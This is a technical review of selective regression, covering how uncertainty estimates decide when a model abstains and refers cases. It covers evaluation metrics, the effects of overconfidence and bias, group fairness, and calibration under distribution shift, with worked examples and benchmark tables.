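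For the area, they use an example of two predictions with squared errors of 1 and 0. If the second prediction's standard deviation is 1, raising the first's from 0.1 to 10 reverses their order and reduces the area from 0.75 to 0.25. If the second's is 0.01, the same increase leaves the order and the area unchanged. With a fixed penalty, the increase would change the loss by the same amount in both cases.

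This proof applies to systems with a fixed penalty, but many systems fix the acceptance rate instead. The area under the risk-coverage curve is decision-aligned for those systems because it is the average selective risk over all acceptance rates, with equal weight on each. Equal weights may not suit a hospital that will never refer more than a fifth of its X-rays, but the hospital can read the selective risk at 80% acceptance directly from the curve.

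### The penalties implied by the likelihood

The likelihood is an average over separate cases, so the argument against calibration error does not apply to it. Schneider and colleagues show which weighting it implies. Suppose all penalties and predicted variances exceed some small number ε, and a penalty λ has weight proportional to 1/λ². For one case with error e and predicted variance v, the system abstains at penalties below v and answers at penalties above it. Adding up the weighted losses gives

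∫ from ε to v of λ × (1/λ²) dλ + ∫ from v to ∞ of e² × (1/λ²) dλ = log v − log ε + e²/v

Apart from constants, this is twice the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. Choosing a model by likelihood is therefore equivalent to choosing it for selective prediction with these weights, half of which fall on penalties between ε and 2ε. If ε is 1 squared month, half of the weight is on penalties below 2 squared months, equivalent to an error of 1.4 months, and only about 1.2% is on penalties of 81 or more. As ε approaches zero, the weight concentrates on abstention penalties near zero. Without a positive lower limit, the integral diverges, so the likelihood is not decision-aligned at all.

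Abstaining adds little loss when the penalty is small, so these weights matter little for cases where both models abstain, but they matter a great deal when a model predicts a tiny variance and makes a large error. Extreme overconfidence therefore lowers the likelihood sharply, even in cases that a user with a realistic penalty would have answered anyway.

Squared error ignores the predicted variance altogether. It matches the loss only when the penalty is infinite and the system always answers.

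Schneider and colleagues propose making the choice of weights explicit, using prior-weighted utility metrics that average the loss over a stated distribution of penalties. For selective regression, they use a Beta(2, 10) distribution multiplied by the target's variance. The most likely penalty is 10% of that variance, and 90% of the weight lies between about 3% and 36%. The resulting metric is a proper scoring rule, so misstating the uncertainty does not improve the expected score.

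They tested this with ten kinds of regression model, from linear regression to deep ensembles, on five small public datasets. They ranked the models by each measure and by their loss at penalties drawn from the same Beta distribution. The table gives the median Kendall correlation between the two rankings over 100 repetitions. A Kendall correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

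| Dataset | Likelihood | Squared error | Calibration error | Curve area | Prior-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Car fuel use | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Building energy | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Power plant | −0.27 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.33 |
| Wine quality | −0.48 | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.66 |

The new metric performs best on every dataset, but the test favors it because the penalties come from the distribution that defines the metric. The failures of the other measures are more informative. On the wine data, the model with the best likelihood tends to have a high selective loss. Schneider and colleagues also raised the most likely abstention penalty from 10% to 20%, 50% and 90% of the target's variance. Their metric remained among the best, and squared error became a better measure with higher penalties,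 as the theory predicts.

A harder test used real payoffs. A wind farm sells electricity a day ahead and loses money when its output differs from its bid, so it may be better not to bid when the forecast is uncertain. The study trained the models on output from a Belgian wind farm between June and November 2024, then calculated the profits from bidding in December. The median correlation with profit was −0.16 for the likelihood, −0.24 for calibration error and −0.07 for the curve area. It was 0.16 for the study's selective-prediction metric and for a second metric designed for picking the best few items from a list. The study describes this agreement as stable and positive, but the 5th percentiles were negative, at −0.16 and −0.11. For this wind farm, even the best measures were little help in predicting which model would earn the most.

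### The minimum pair

Evaluating a selective regressor requires at least the risk-acceptance curve and a binned comparison of predicted variance v with squared error, as in ENCE. The curve shows whether declining the most uncertain cases reduces the error. The binned comparison shows whether cases with v below a threshold λ also have an expected squared error below λ. If mean squared error matches predicted variance at every level, so that cases with a predicted variance of 60 have a mean squared error of 60, then answering when v ≤ λ is the best possible rule that uses only v.

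Neither ENCE nor the curve can replace the other. Multiplying every variance by the same factor changes ENCE but not the curve. Giving all five X-rays a variance of 120.4 would make ENCE exactly zero, but the curve would still be flat. Average interval coverage complements the curve less well than ENCE does, because it can miss overconfidence about the hard cases.

A hospital that refers a fixed share of X-rays can choose them using only the ranking of the model's uncertainty estimates. It still needs the binned comparison if doctors will see those estimates alongside the model's answers. Wibbeke and colleagues suggest about 100 test cases per bin, or roughly 1,000 for ten bins. The results should include the ratio of RMSE to RMV in each bin as well as the ENCE average, because a ratio above 1 means the model is overconfident in that bin.

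## How does overconfidence spoil the decision to abstain?

Overconfidence can make a selective prediction system answer the wrong cases, and it also makes the answered cases look more accurate than they are.

### A threshold that lets in too much

Suppose a bone-age model's true expected squared error is spread evenly from 0 to 200 squared months across X-rays, and each referral counts as a loss of 81, as before. With correct variances, the system answers the 40.5% of X-rays whose expected squared error is at most 81 and refers the rest, for an average loss of 64.6. The average loss would be 100 if it answered every X-ray and 81 if it referred every one.

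If every predicted variance is half the true value, the system still answers whenever the predicted variance is at most 81, so it accepts true expected errors of up to 162. It answers 81% of the X-rays, and half of those have an expected error above 81, the loss assigned to a referral. The mean squared error of the answers is 81, although their predicted variances average only 40.5. An answer therefore has the same average loss as a referral, so the hospital would do equally well if it referred every child.

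Moderate overconfidence is enough to cause this. If the errors are Gaussian, 90% intervals computed from the halved variances still contain about 76% of targets. Laves and colleagues measured only 50% for bone age, which corresponds to variances about six times too small. If its variances were too small by that factor, the system in this example would answer every X-ray.

A hospital that refers a fixed share of X-rays avoids this problem, because halving every variance leaves the order unchanged.

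### Selection favors underestimates

Random errors in the predicted variance can make abstention less effective even at a fixed acceptance rate. Suppose the true variance is 1 for every input and the predictions have no bias, but the predicted variance is 0.5 for a random half of the inputs and 2 for the rest. The average predicted variance is 1.25, so the model is underconfident on average. If the system answers only the half with the lower predicted variance, its predicted selective risk is 0.5, but its actual risk is 1, the same as if it had answered every input.

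A low predicted variance can come from an easy input or from an underestimate, and a rule that selects inputs with low predicted variance will select both kinds. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the value most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01.

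The estimates usually contain some information about the true variance. Suppose the true variance is 1 for half of the inputs and 4 for the other half, and the model's estimate for each input is randomly either half or double the true value.

| Predicted variance | Share of inputs | Average true variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 25% | 4 |

At an acceptance rate of 50%, the system answers the inputs with a predicted variance of 0.5 and half of those with a predicted variance of 2. Its selective risk is 1.75, compared with 1 for a perfect ordering and 2.5 for a random one, so the random errors eliminate half of the possible reduction in risk. A single scale factor cannot correct these errors. The predicted variances average 3.125 and the true ones 2.5, so every prediction would have to be divided by 1.25 to match the averages. The lowest prediction would then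 fall from 0.5 to 0.4 for inputs whose true variance is 1, making it even more overconfident.

The most extreme estimates tend to come from the smallest samples. *Decision System Engineering* notes that six of Pennsylvania's 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as expected if size made no difference. Likewise, a model's lowest predicted variances may often be for kinds of input that were rare in training, because it had little data for estimating their variance.

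### Bias can reverse the order

Suppose the inputs fall into two groups of equal size. Group A has a noise variance of 1 and no bias. Group B has a noise variance of 0.25 and a squared bias of 4. Group B might be children with a rare condition. Their X-rays would be sharp and easy for radiologists to agree on, but a network trained mostly on healthy children would get their ages wrong.

The expected squared error is 1 for group A and 4.25 for group B, or 2.625 overall. If the model predicts only the noise variance, a system that answers half of the inputs will answer group B. Selective risk then rises to 4.25. Answering group A instead would have lowered it to 1, and abstaining at random would have left it at 2.625 on average. The 90% intervals for group B extend 0.82 on either side of predictions that are off by 2, so they contain only about 1% of targets.

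The reversal depends on how much of the bias the predicted variance misses. A variance fitted to residuals can include some of the bias, and here a fifth of the squared bias is enough to correct the order, because 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.05. But a system with an abstention cost of 2 keeps answering group B until the variance includes about 44% of the squared bias.

Some methods assume that forecasts are unbiased. *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time-series Forecasting* equates the expected squared error of a forecast with the conditional variance, which is correct only if the forecast equals the true conditional mean. In practice, the network's variance output may still include some of the error from bias.

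Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a general version for any loss. They split the expected loss into the noise and the regret, which is the excess over the best possible prediction. For squared error, the regret is (m(x) − f(x))², and the best order for reducing selective risk again uses the sum of the two. They also consider systems that must keep both the average loss and the average regret below set limits, and prove that the best rule then compares a threshold with

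(1 − w) × noise + w × regret

for some weight w between ½ and 1. Ranking by noise alone would require w = 0, so it is never the best rule in general.

At w = 1, only the regret counts. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) studies this rule, which abstains when a better model could predict much more accurately. The rule would answer a very noisy case if the predicted mean were right, so it doesn't suit a hospital that wants small errors.

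Some estimates of epistemic uncertainty are even worse for deciding when to abstain. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules*, Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) derive one from the logarithmic score. This estimate divides the disagreement between ensemble members by their predicted variances. Suppose the members' means have a variance of 1 for each of two inputs, and every member predicts a noise variance of 1 for the first input and 9 for the second. The estimate is then 1 for the first and 0.11 for the second, so the noisier input looks safer. This estimate did poorly in their selective prediction tests with deep ensembles, and they recommend total uncertainty instead.

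### Why the answered cases look safe

The table compares the predicted and actual selective risk in the main examples. Its last column gives the lowest possible risk with the same predictions and acceptance rate.

| Example | Acceptance rate | Predicted risk | Actual risk | Risk if all answered | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved variances | 81% | 40.5 | 81 | 100 | 81 |
| Random errors in variance | 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
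| Bias in group B | 50% | 0.25 | 4.25 | 2.625 | 1 |

In each case, the model's own figures make the answers look at least twice as accurate as they are. Staff also see the system refer many cases, which may reassure them that it abstains when it should.

Ordinary use of the system may not correct this impression. Radiologists read only the X-rays that the system refers, so the hospital collects correct ages only for those. In the example with bias, the system refers group A, whose predicted variance is exactly right, so the model would look well calibrated when compared with the radiologists' readings. In the example with random errors, the referred cases have a predicted variance of 2 and an actual error of 1. The model would appear to overestimate its error, and the hospital might raise the threshold.

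The hospital can find the problem by having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the model answered. If the errors are Gaussian, the mean squared error of 50 cases has a standard error of about 20%, which is small enough to distinguish an actual risk of 1 from a predicted 0.5. The bias in group B would show up after a few cases, since almost every target in that group lies outside its predicted interval.

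Averaging the predicted uncertainties cannot replace labels. *When Alpha Breaks* (2026) studies models that rank stocks. The uncertainty estimates could rank individual stocks by likely error, but combining them did not reliably detect when the whole model was failing. The proposed trading system therefore uses a separate check to decide each day whether to rely on the model.

### Calibration within the accepted set

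In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) made selective calibration, meaning accurate confidence among the answered cases, a goal in itself. For example, among the patients for whom a model gives an answer of 70% risk of lung cancer, 70% should develop it. A ​model can reasonably answer for a patient with a 30% risk, even though the outcome is uncertain, because the correct risk is useful to a doctor.

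One method leaves the original model unchanged and trains a second network to reject cases where the model's confidence is unreliable, while still accepting a required share of cases. The second network is trained on artificially altered versions of the training set to prepare it for unfamiliar data. On image classification and lung cancer risk prediction, this method's calibration error, averaged over acceptance rates, was 18–25% lower than that of ordinary confidence-based selection.

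The equivalent for regression is that, among the answered inputs, mean squared error should match predicted variance at every level of predicted variance. If the selection rule uses only predicted variance, it answers all or none of the inputs at each level, apart from ties at the cutoff. A model that is calibrated at every level therefore stays calibrated on the inputs it answers. This no longer holds if anything else affects selection. Suppose the X-rays with a predicted variance of 60 come equally from two clinics, with expected squared errors of 40 and 80. If the first clinic sends all its X-rays to its own radiologist, the system answers only those from the second, and their mean squared error is 80.

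Average interval coverage gives even less protection. If the noise is Gaussian, the 90% intervals in the example with random errors contain 76% of the answered targets and 98% of the referred ones. Widening every interval by about 12% brings total coverage to 90%, but coverage among the answered cases is still only 81%.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, study this problem for conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to build intervals with the right average coverage. They cite an earlier drug-screening classification task in which more than 30% of the seemingly promising predictions were wrong, despite a nominal error rate of 1%. They found the same kind of failure in regression. When a network predicted how strongly drugs bind to their targets, the intervals for the drug-target pairs selected as most promising missed the true value far too often. Jin and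 Ren warn that selecting cases for their short intervals also invalidates the intervals.

Their solution is to compute a new interval for each selected case, using only the held-out cases that the same rule would have selected in its place. This restores the stated coverage among selected cases if the held-out and new data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. However, it does not improve a poor selection rule's choice of cases.

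### The gap to a perfect ordering

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares classifiers with a perfect ordering, which ranks every correctly classified input ahead of every misclassified one. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, a perfect ordering gives 100% accuracy on the accepted inputs up to an acceptance rate of 80%. At an acceptance rate of 90%, the accuracy is 80/90, or 89%. The selective classification gap is the difference between this ideal accuracy and the classifier's actual accuracy at the same acceptance rate.

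They attribute the gap to five sources. Labels may be inherently unpredictable, the model may be too limited to learn the best classification, and its confidence scores may rank predictions in the wrong order. A finite test set adds random variation. The fifth source is a group of practical problems, mainly incomplete optimization and distribution shift.

Their experiments vary these sources. Larger networks had smaller gaps on two image datasets. In a small test with language models, they measured the area of the gap over all acceptance rates on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. This area was 0.107 for a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 for one with 12 billion. The smaller model's area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter.

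To test the order of the scores, they compared ordinary confidence with temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed the gap. An ensemble of five networks reduced the gap most. They also trained a second network to predict the first one's mistakes from its internal features. On a dataset with 100 image classes, its predictions improved substantially on ordinary and temperature-scaled confidence, but not on the ensemble's. If a second network predicts mistakes better than the model's own confidence does, the model's internal features contain information about its errors that its confidence scores leave out.

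Rabanser and Papernot also state that the five terms add up to an upper bound on the gap, but their definition of the second term is faulty. It compares the probability that the classifier is right with the probability of class 1, so it is zero for any classifier that always predicts class 1. If every input has a 10% chance of belonging to class 1, such a classifier is right 10% of the time. At a 10% acceptance rate, its gap is 90 percentage points, but the noise, model and ordering terms add up to only 10.

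Measuring how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one would fix the bound. But the noise and model terms would then account for every error among the answered cases, so the ordering term would count some of them twice. The five sources are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a way to divide up the gap. Rabanser and Papernot also warn that the terms interact.

### What carries over to regression

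All five sources also exist in regression, but the perfect ordering needs a different definition because predictions are not simply right or wrong. *Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting* (2026) defines it as ordering forecasts by their actual errors. It proves that the excess selective risk is at most the largest possible error times the share of answered cases that the perfect ordering would leave out. If this share is 5% and no squared error exceeds 900, the excess is at most 45. The bound is not very informative when a few errors can be very large.

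No system can order cases as well as their actual errors would, because those errors include noise. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 everywhere, keeping the half of the cases with the smallest errors gives a selective risk of 0.14, but no rule based on the inputs can get below 1.

Paplhám and colleagues instead use the true expected loss for each input, which they estimate from datasets where many people labelled the same item, such as face photographs with repeated age guesses. The selective risk then splits exactly into the lowest risk possible with the same predictions and the extra risk from ranking inputs in the wrong order. In the example with bias, the selective risk of 4.25 is the sum of 1 and 3.25. They also rescale the area under the risk curve so that 0 means the best order and 1 a random one. The same calculation at a single acceptance rate gives (4.25 − 1) / (2.625 −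 1) = 2 for this example, which means the extra risk is twice that of a random order.

The result about temperature scaling holds in a stronger form for regression. Multiplying every variance by the same factor never changes the order of the confidence scores, while temperature scaling occasionally can when there are three or more classes. The allowance for a finite test set applies less well to regression, because the argument behind it requires losses between 0 and 1, and a few large squared errors can dominate a regression test.

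A poor system can still have a small gap. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) took 10,000 predictions from an image classifier and changed 300 of the least confident correct ones to wrong ones. A standard measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones rose from 93.7 to 98.1, although the classifier had become worse. The area under the risk curve rose from 0.438 to 0.605, correctly reflecting the decline. They warn that subtracting the ideal area, as the gap does, brings the problem back. The same can happen in regression if a model makes larger errors on cases that it already ranks last.

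Some regression studies use other measures. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) uses R² on the answered cases, which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the targets. That variance depends on which cases the system answers. If the mean squared error falls from 30 to 20 but the variance of the children's ages falls from 1,600 to 400, R² drops from 0.98 to 0.95 even though the answers have become more accurate.

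### Groups that lose from abstention

Even when abstention lowers the overall error, it can raise the error for some groups. In *Selective Regression under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2022) found this when they predicted medical expenses for 662 women and 338 men. As the system abstained more often, the error fell for women but rose for men.

They constructed an example to explain it. Two inputs, X₁ and X₂, are uniform between 0 and 1, and the mean of the target is X₁ + X₂. For the 90% of people in the majority, the noise variance is 0.1X₁ + 0.15X₂. For the minority it is 0.1X₁ + 0.15(1 − X₂), so a high X₂ means more noise for the majority and less for the minority. The system is not given group membership, so the correct variance given the inputs is the average of the two variances weighted by group size, 0.1X₁ + 0.12X₂ + 0.015, which mostly follows the majority.

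The table gives the mean squared errors that follow from these formulas when the system ranks people by this variance or by the variance given X₁ alone.

| Acceptance rate | Both inputs, majority | Both inputs, minority | X₁ only, either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 0.082 | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| 10% | 0.037 | 0.146 | 0.080 |

The predicted variance is perfectly calibrated for the population. At an acceptance rate of 50%, it averages 0.088 among the answered cases, which equals their overall error. But the minority's error is 0.140, so the model is overconfident about them. When the system ranks people by X₁ alone, the error falls for both groups as the system answers fewer cases. But the overall error at the same acceptance rate is higher, 0.100 instead of 0.088, because the majority's error falls less than it does when the system ranks people by predicted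 variance.

Shah and colleagues propose that no group's error should rise as the system answers fewer cases. They prove that this holds if the features used for prediction give the correct mean and variance for each group. A group's error is then the average variance of its answered cases, and the system abstains first on the cases with the highest variance.

To find such features, the method trains a separate predictor for each group on top of shared features. If a group's own predictor does better than one chosen at random, the features are missing a difference between the groups, and a penalty changes them during training. The method needs group labels only for training. One version uses the Gaussian likelihood, and the other fits the mean first and then the variance from squared residuals.

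The table shows the area under each group's risk curve without and with the penalty (lower is better). In the crime data, the minority group is communities that are at least 20% Black. In the data on infants' cognitive test scores, it is boys.

| Data and method | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses, likelihood | 0.0442 → 0.0167 | 0.0342 → 0.0207 |
| Medical expenses, residuals | 0.0175 → 0.0120 | 0.0129 → 0.0087 |
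| Crime rates, likelihood | 0.0345 → 0.0296 | 0.0040 → 0.0045 |
| Crime rates, residuals | 0.0442 → 0.0375 | 0.0060 → 0.0082 |
| Treated infants, likelihood | 0.3509 → 0.2849 | 0.2000 → 0.2024 |
| Untreated infants, likelihood | 0.1983 → 0.1877 | 0.2144 → 0.2169 |

The minority's average improved in all six comparisons, while the majority did slightly worse in four. Some of the evidence is thin. The test set for treated infants contained only about 28 children, and the minority's improvement was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Abstention doesn't always harm a minority. In the crime data, the error fell for both groups as the system answered fewer cases, even without the penalty, though the minority's error remained several times larger. On medical expenses, however, the error rose for both groups when the residual method was used without the penalty.

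Referral can also be a burden. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analyze hypothetical systems for credit and criminal risk under UK law. Groups with little training data may receive more uncertain predictions, so a uniform threshold would refer their members more often for human decisions, which are slower and less consistent. The researchers argue that showing the prediction with a warning carries less legal risk than withholding it, but do not claim to know which leads to better decisions. Correcting a model's overconfidence about a minority can therefore reduce bad predictions for that group while subjecting more of its members to the burden of referral.

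## How do the estimates hold up when the test data differ?

A network learns how large its errors tend to be on the kinds of input in its training data. Training does not make the predicted variance match the error on other kinds of input. Under distribution shift, when a model is used on data that differ from its training data, errors often grow much faster than predicted variances, and the model becomes overconfident.

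For inputs between 0 and 1, the line x − 1/6 is the best linear fit to y = x² plus noise. Its 90% intervals extend about 0.21 either side of the line and contain about 90% of held-out targets for inputs in that range. At x = 1.2, the true mean is 1.44, but the line predicts 1.03. The interval there has the same width but contains only about 2% of targets.

Held-out data from the original range cannot show whether the intervals are accurate beyond x = 1. If the true relation switched from the curve to the line x − 1/6 at x = 1, the training and held-out data would be the same, but the intervals beyond x = 1 would contain 96% of targets. A calibration procedure that uses only the original data must produce the same intervals in both cases, so their coverage will be wrong in at least one.

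Milder shifts change only the mix of cases. In an earlier example, a model's 90% intervals contained the target for 99% of the children in one half of the data and 81% in the other. If 80% of the children at another hospital resemble those in the second half, coverage there is 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 81%, or about 85%. Someone could find this problem in the original data, but only by checking the two halves separately.

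The relation between input and target can also change while the inputs stay the same. For example, radiologists at the second hospital might assign higher bone ages to the same images, and we could detect this only with new labels.

A shift in the test data does not always make uncertainty estimates overconfident. *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a predictor that is always wrong by exactly one unit. Intervals that extend one unit either side of its predictions contain every target, whatever distribution the inputs come from.

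### A benchmark of shifted images

Most early tests of calibration under distribution shift dealt with classification. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) introduced a benchmark for regression. It has 12 datasets of small images, each with 6,592 to 20,614 training images. Six datasets are synthetic, including two with no shift for comparison, and the other six contain real images.

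The study compared five basic methods using the same standard image network. The first predicts a single number and adds a conformal interval of constant width. The second trains five such networks and bases the interval on their disagreement. The third predicts a Gaussian mean and variance, the fourth combines five of these Gaussian networks, and the fifth is quantile regression. Before testing, the study moved the ends of each method's intervals by a constant so that exactly 90% of validation targets fell inside. This removes any average overconfidence from training, so if far fewer than 90% of targets fall inside the intervals on the test images, the shift must be the cause.

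The table shows the interval coverage on test images, averaged over five networks or ensembles.

| Target | Training data | Test data | Gaussian ensemble | Range of all five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells (synthetic) | 1–200 | 1–200 | 90% | 90–91% |
| Number of cells | 51–150 | 1–200 | 59% | 50–59% |
| Number of cells | Under 50 or over 150 | 1–200 | 71% | 64–71% |
| Angle of a chair (synthetic) | 0–90° | 0–90° | 91% | 90–91% |
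| Angle of a chair | 15–75° | 0–90° | 62% | 61–66% |
| Angle of a chair | 0–30° or 60–90° | 0–90° | 73% | 66–75% |
| Wealth, from satellite images | Some African countries | Other African countries | 87% | 82–87% |
| Heart volume, from ultrasound | After contraction | Before contraction | 80% | 60–80% |
| Brain tumour size | Some MRI scans | Other scans, chosen at random | 87% | 87–89% |
| Skin lesion size | Austria | Australia | 82% | 71–82% |
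| Area of cell nuclei | Two tissue collections | A third collection | 55% | 55–84% |
| Area of buildings | Austin and Chicago | Rural Austria | 81% | 64–81% |

When the training and test data came from the same distribution, all five methods were almost perfectly calibrated. On the real datasets, where the distributions differed, none of them reached 90% coverage. The conformal intervals also fell short, because their coverage guarantee requires the calibration and test data to be exchangeable.

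The averages understate how badly the intervals failed on unfamiliar images because they also include familiar ones. In the second row, half of the possible cell counts lie within the training range. If the test counts are evenly spread and the intervals still contained 90% of the targets within that range, they contained about 10% to 27% of the targets outside it. The same calculation for chairs at extreme angles gives less than 10% for every method except quantile regression.

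Interval coverage also fell step by step as Gustafsson and colleagues widened the range of test targets. Across the datasets, coverage was generally lower where prediction error had grown more between validation and test images. The nuclei dataset was an exception. Constant-width conformal intervals had the highest coverage there, at 84%, while the Gaussian ensemble's intervals contained only 55% of targets, even though they were longer than the conformal intervals on the validation images. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain this.

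It is also hard to predict how harmful a shift will be. The building task had two other test sets, from Vienna and from Kitsap County in Washington State. The results showed no clear pattern, although both places might seem more similar to the American training cities than rural Austria is.

### Rejecting unfamiliar images

The other five methods add a selection rule to the Gaussian network or the Gaussian ensemble. Before its final layers, the network turns each image into 512 numbers, called features. Gustafsson and colleagues fitted a mixture of four Gaussians to the features of the training images. The feature-density rule rejects a new image as unfamiliar if its features have a low density under this mixture. A similar rule rejects an image if its features are far, on average, from those of the ten nearest training images. For comparison, they also tested a rule that rejects images with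 high predicted variance. They set each rule's threshold so that the system would answer 95% of the validation images.

The table shows interval coverage on the answered test images for the single Gaussian network, with the acceptance rate in brackets.

| Dataset | No rejection | Predicted variance | Feature density | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, extremes missing from training | 54% | 69% (69%) | 89% (54%) | 86% (57%) |
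| Cells, middle missing from training | 66% | 65% (97%) | 89% (49%) | 87% (54%) |
| Chairs, extremes missing from training | 62% | 65% (92%) | 90% (66%) | 86% (70%) |
| Heart volume | 73% | 75% (69%) | 75% (71%) | 74% (91%) |
| Skin lesions | 80% | 80% (78%) | 82% (85%) | 81% (93%) |
| Cell nuclei | 59% | 59% (100%) | 60% (91%) | 61% (85%) |
| Buildings | 70% | 73% (71%) | 77% (65%) | 65% (84%) |

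Rejecting images by predicted variance helped substantially only when the extreme cell counts were missing from the training data. When the middle counts were missing, the system still made predictions for 97% of the test images, which means the network predicted ordinary variances for counts absent from training.

Feature density restored nearly correct interval coverage on all the synthetic datasets. When the training data lacked the extreme counts, the system answered 54% of the images, close to the half with familiar counts. The averages imply that the intervals for the rejected images contained only about 14% of their targets. On heart volume, the system rejected 29% of the images, but their intervals contained about 68% of the targets, compared with 75% for the images it answered, so rejection did little to separate the worse intervals from the better ones.

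When the Gaussian ensemble rejected the heart images on which its members disagreed most, its interval coverage fell from 80% to 76%. Disagreement also widens the ensemble's intervals, so this rule may have removed some of the intervals most likely to contain their targets. The remaining predictions could still have been more accurate, but the benchmark does not report their selective risk.

Gustafsson and colleagues do not explain the gap between synthetic and real images, but they suggest that real images may need a better density model than a simple mixture of Gaussians. Changing the number of Gaussians in the mixture, the number of neighbours or the distance measure made no consistent difference.

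The make-up of the test sets may also explain part of the gap between the synthetic and real datasets. In the shifted synthetic datasets, between half and two-thirds of the possible targets lie within the training range, so a system can recover by predicting only on familiar images. In most of the real datasets, every test image comes from a new place, a new collection or a different phase of the heartbeat. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images might reject nearly all of them, and a system that still predicts on 71% of the images has to rely on intervals that the shift has made too narrow. Mixing unshifted images into the real test sets would show how much of the gap this difference explains.

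### Blood pressure in new patients

The European measurement project QUMPHY compared eight uncertainty methods, seven of which apply to regression. It used signals from photoplethysmography, the optical pulse measurement in smartwatches and hospital finger clips. The networks predicted blood pressure from ten-second signals (*Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification*, 2026). The intended uses include wearable devices, but the data came from surgical patients, whose blood pressure was also measured inside an artery.

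The project trained two kinds of network in two settings. In the first, the training and test data contained different signals from the same 1,293 patients. The second used 1,158 patients for training, 144 others for testing and a further 45 for recalibration. A deep ensemble of the larger network had a mean absolute error in systolic pressure of 8.6 mmHg on patients seen in training and 12.3 mmHg on new ones. Predicting the training median for everyone would have given an error of 14.9 mmHg.

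The table shows interval coverage for the larger network's systolic predictions. The intervals span one standard deviation on either side of the mean, or the equivalent percentiles, and should contain 68.3% of targets.

| Method | Same patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian network | 65.5% | 64.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 74.1% | 67.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Quantile regression | 65.2% | 64.9% |
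| Deep ensemble, variances rescaled | 70.4% | 63.5% |
| Single network, conformal | 68.3% | 58.9% |
| Quantile regression, conformal | 67.0% | 60.8% |

The deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout stayed close to the correct level on new patients. Their ENCE, a binned comparison of predicted and actual errors, was also low, at 0.041 and 0.058 respectively. The corrections that used held-out data worked well for familiar patients but made the intervals too narrow for new ones. QUMPHY suggests that the recalibration and test patients may have been too different, or that there may have been an error in the implementation, and draws no firm conclusion about which method is best for new patients. The 16,200 recalibration signals came from only 45 patients, so an unusually predictable group could easily have made the intervals too narrow.

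These results are more encouraging than those for images, but the test was milder. The new patients came from the same database as the other patients, and the project trained a separate network for each setting instead of applying one network to a new population. The predictions were also not very informative, despite their good average calibration. If the errors are Gaussian, a mean absolute error of 12.3 mmHg corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 mmHg, compared with 19 mmHg for the patients' blood pressures. In plots, individual errors matched the predicted uncertainty poorly, especially for new patients, so a selection rule might still refer the wrong cases.

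Held-out data can also be misleading when they include repeated measurements of the units used for training. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* tested this with simulated aircraft engines, using 95% conformal intervals of constant width. When the held-out data came from engines that the model had not trained on, the intervals contained 96% of targets for new engines. When the data came from the training engines at other points in their lives, the held-out errors were smaller, which made the intervals about a quarter narrower and reduced their coverage on new engines to 90%. When the results were grouped by remaining life, coverage in the worst group fell from 90% to 78%.

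### Do newer benchmarks agree?

Benchmarks from 2026 confirm the main finding of 2023 for models trained from scratch. The engineering benchmark tests 12 methods on seven datasets, including ones on concrete strength, ship resistance and air pollution. For each dataset, it compares a random split with two levels of shift. Under soft shift, the test data overlap with the training data but have a different mix of cases. Under hard shift, five datasets require extrapolation, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data. In the other two, the relation between input and target changes.

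The table shows average interval coverage for the neural methods, whose intervals should contain 95% of targets. In each dataset, the worst group is the subgroup with the lowest coverage.

| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| Variational inference | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% |
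| Quantile regression | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% |

Average coverage under hard shift ranged from 40% to 75% across the 11 methods that always give an interval. Coverage averaged 46% on the extrapolation datasets and 81% on the two where the relation changed. No method was consistently best. Outside the training range, a method's predictions depend on its built-in assumptions, and different assumptions fit different datasets. Decision trees, for example, keep predicting the last value they learned, while the networks continue a trend. For buildings with more glass than any in the training data, the true heating load averaged 25.4 kWh/m². The deep ensemble predicted an average of 24.5, and two tree-based methods predicted 22.8.

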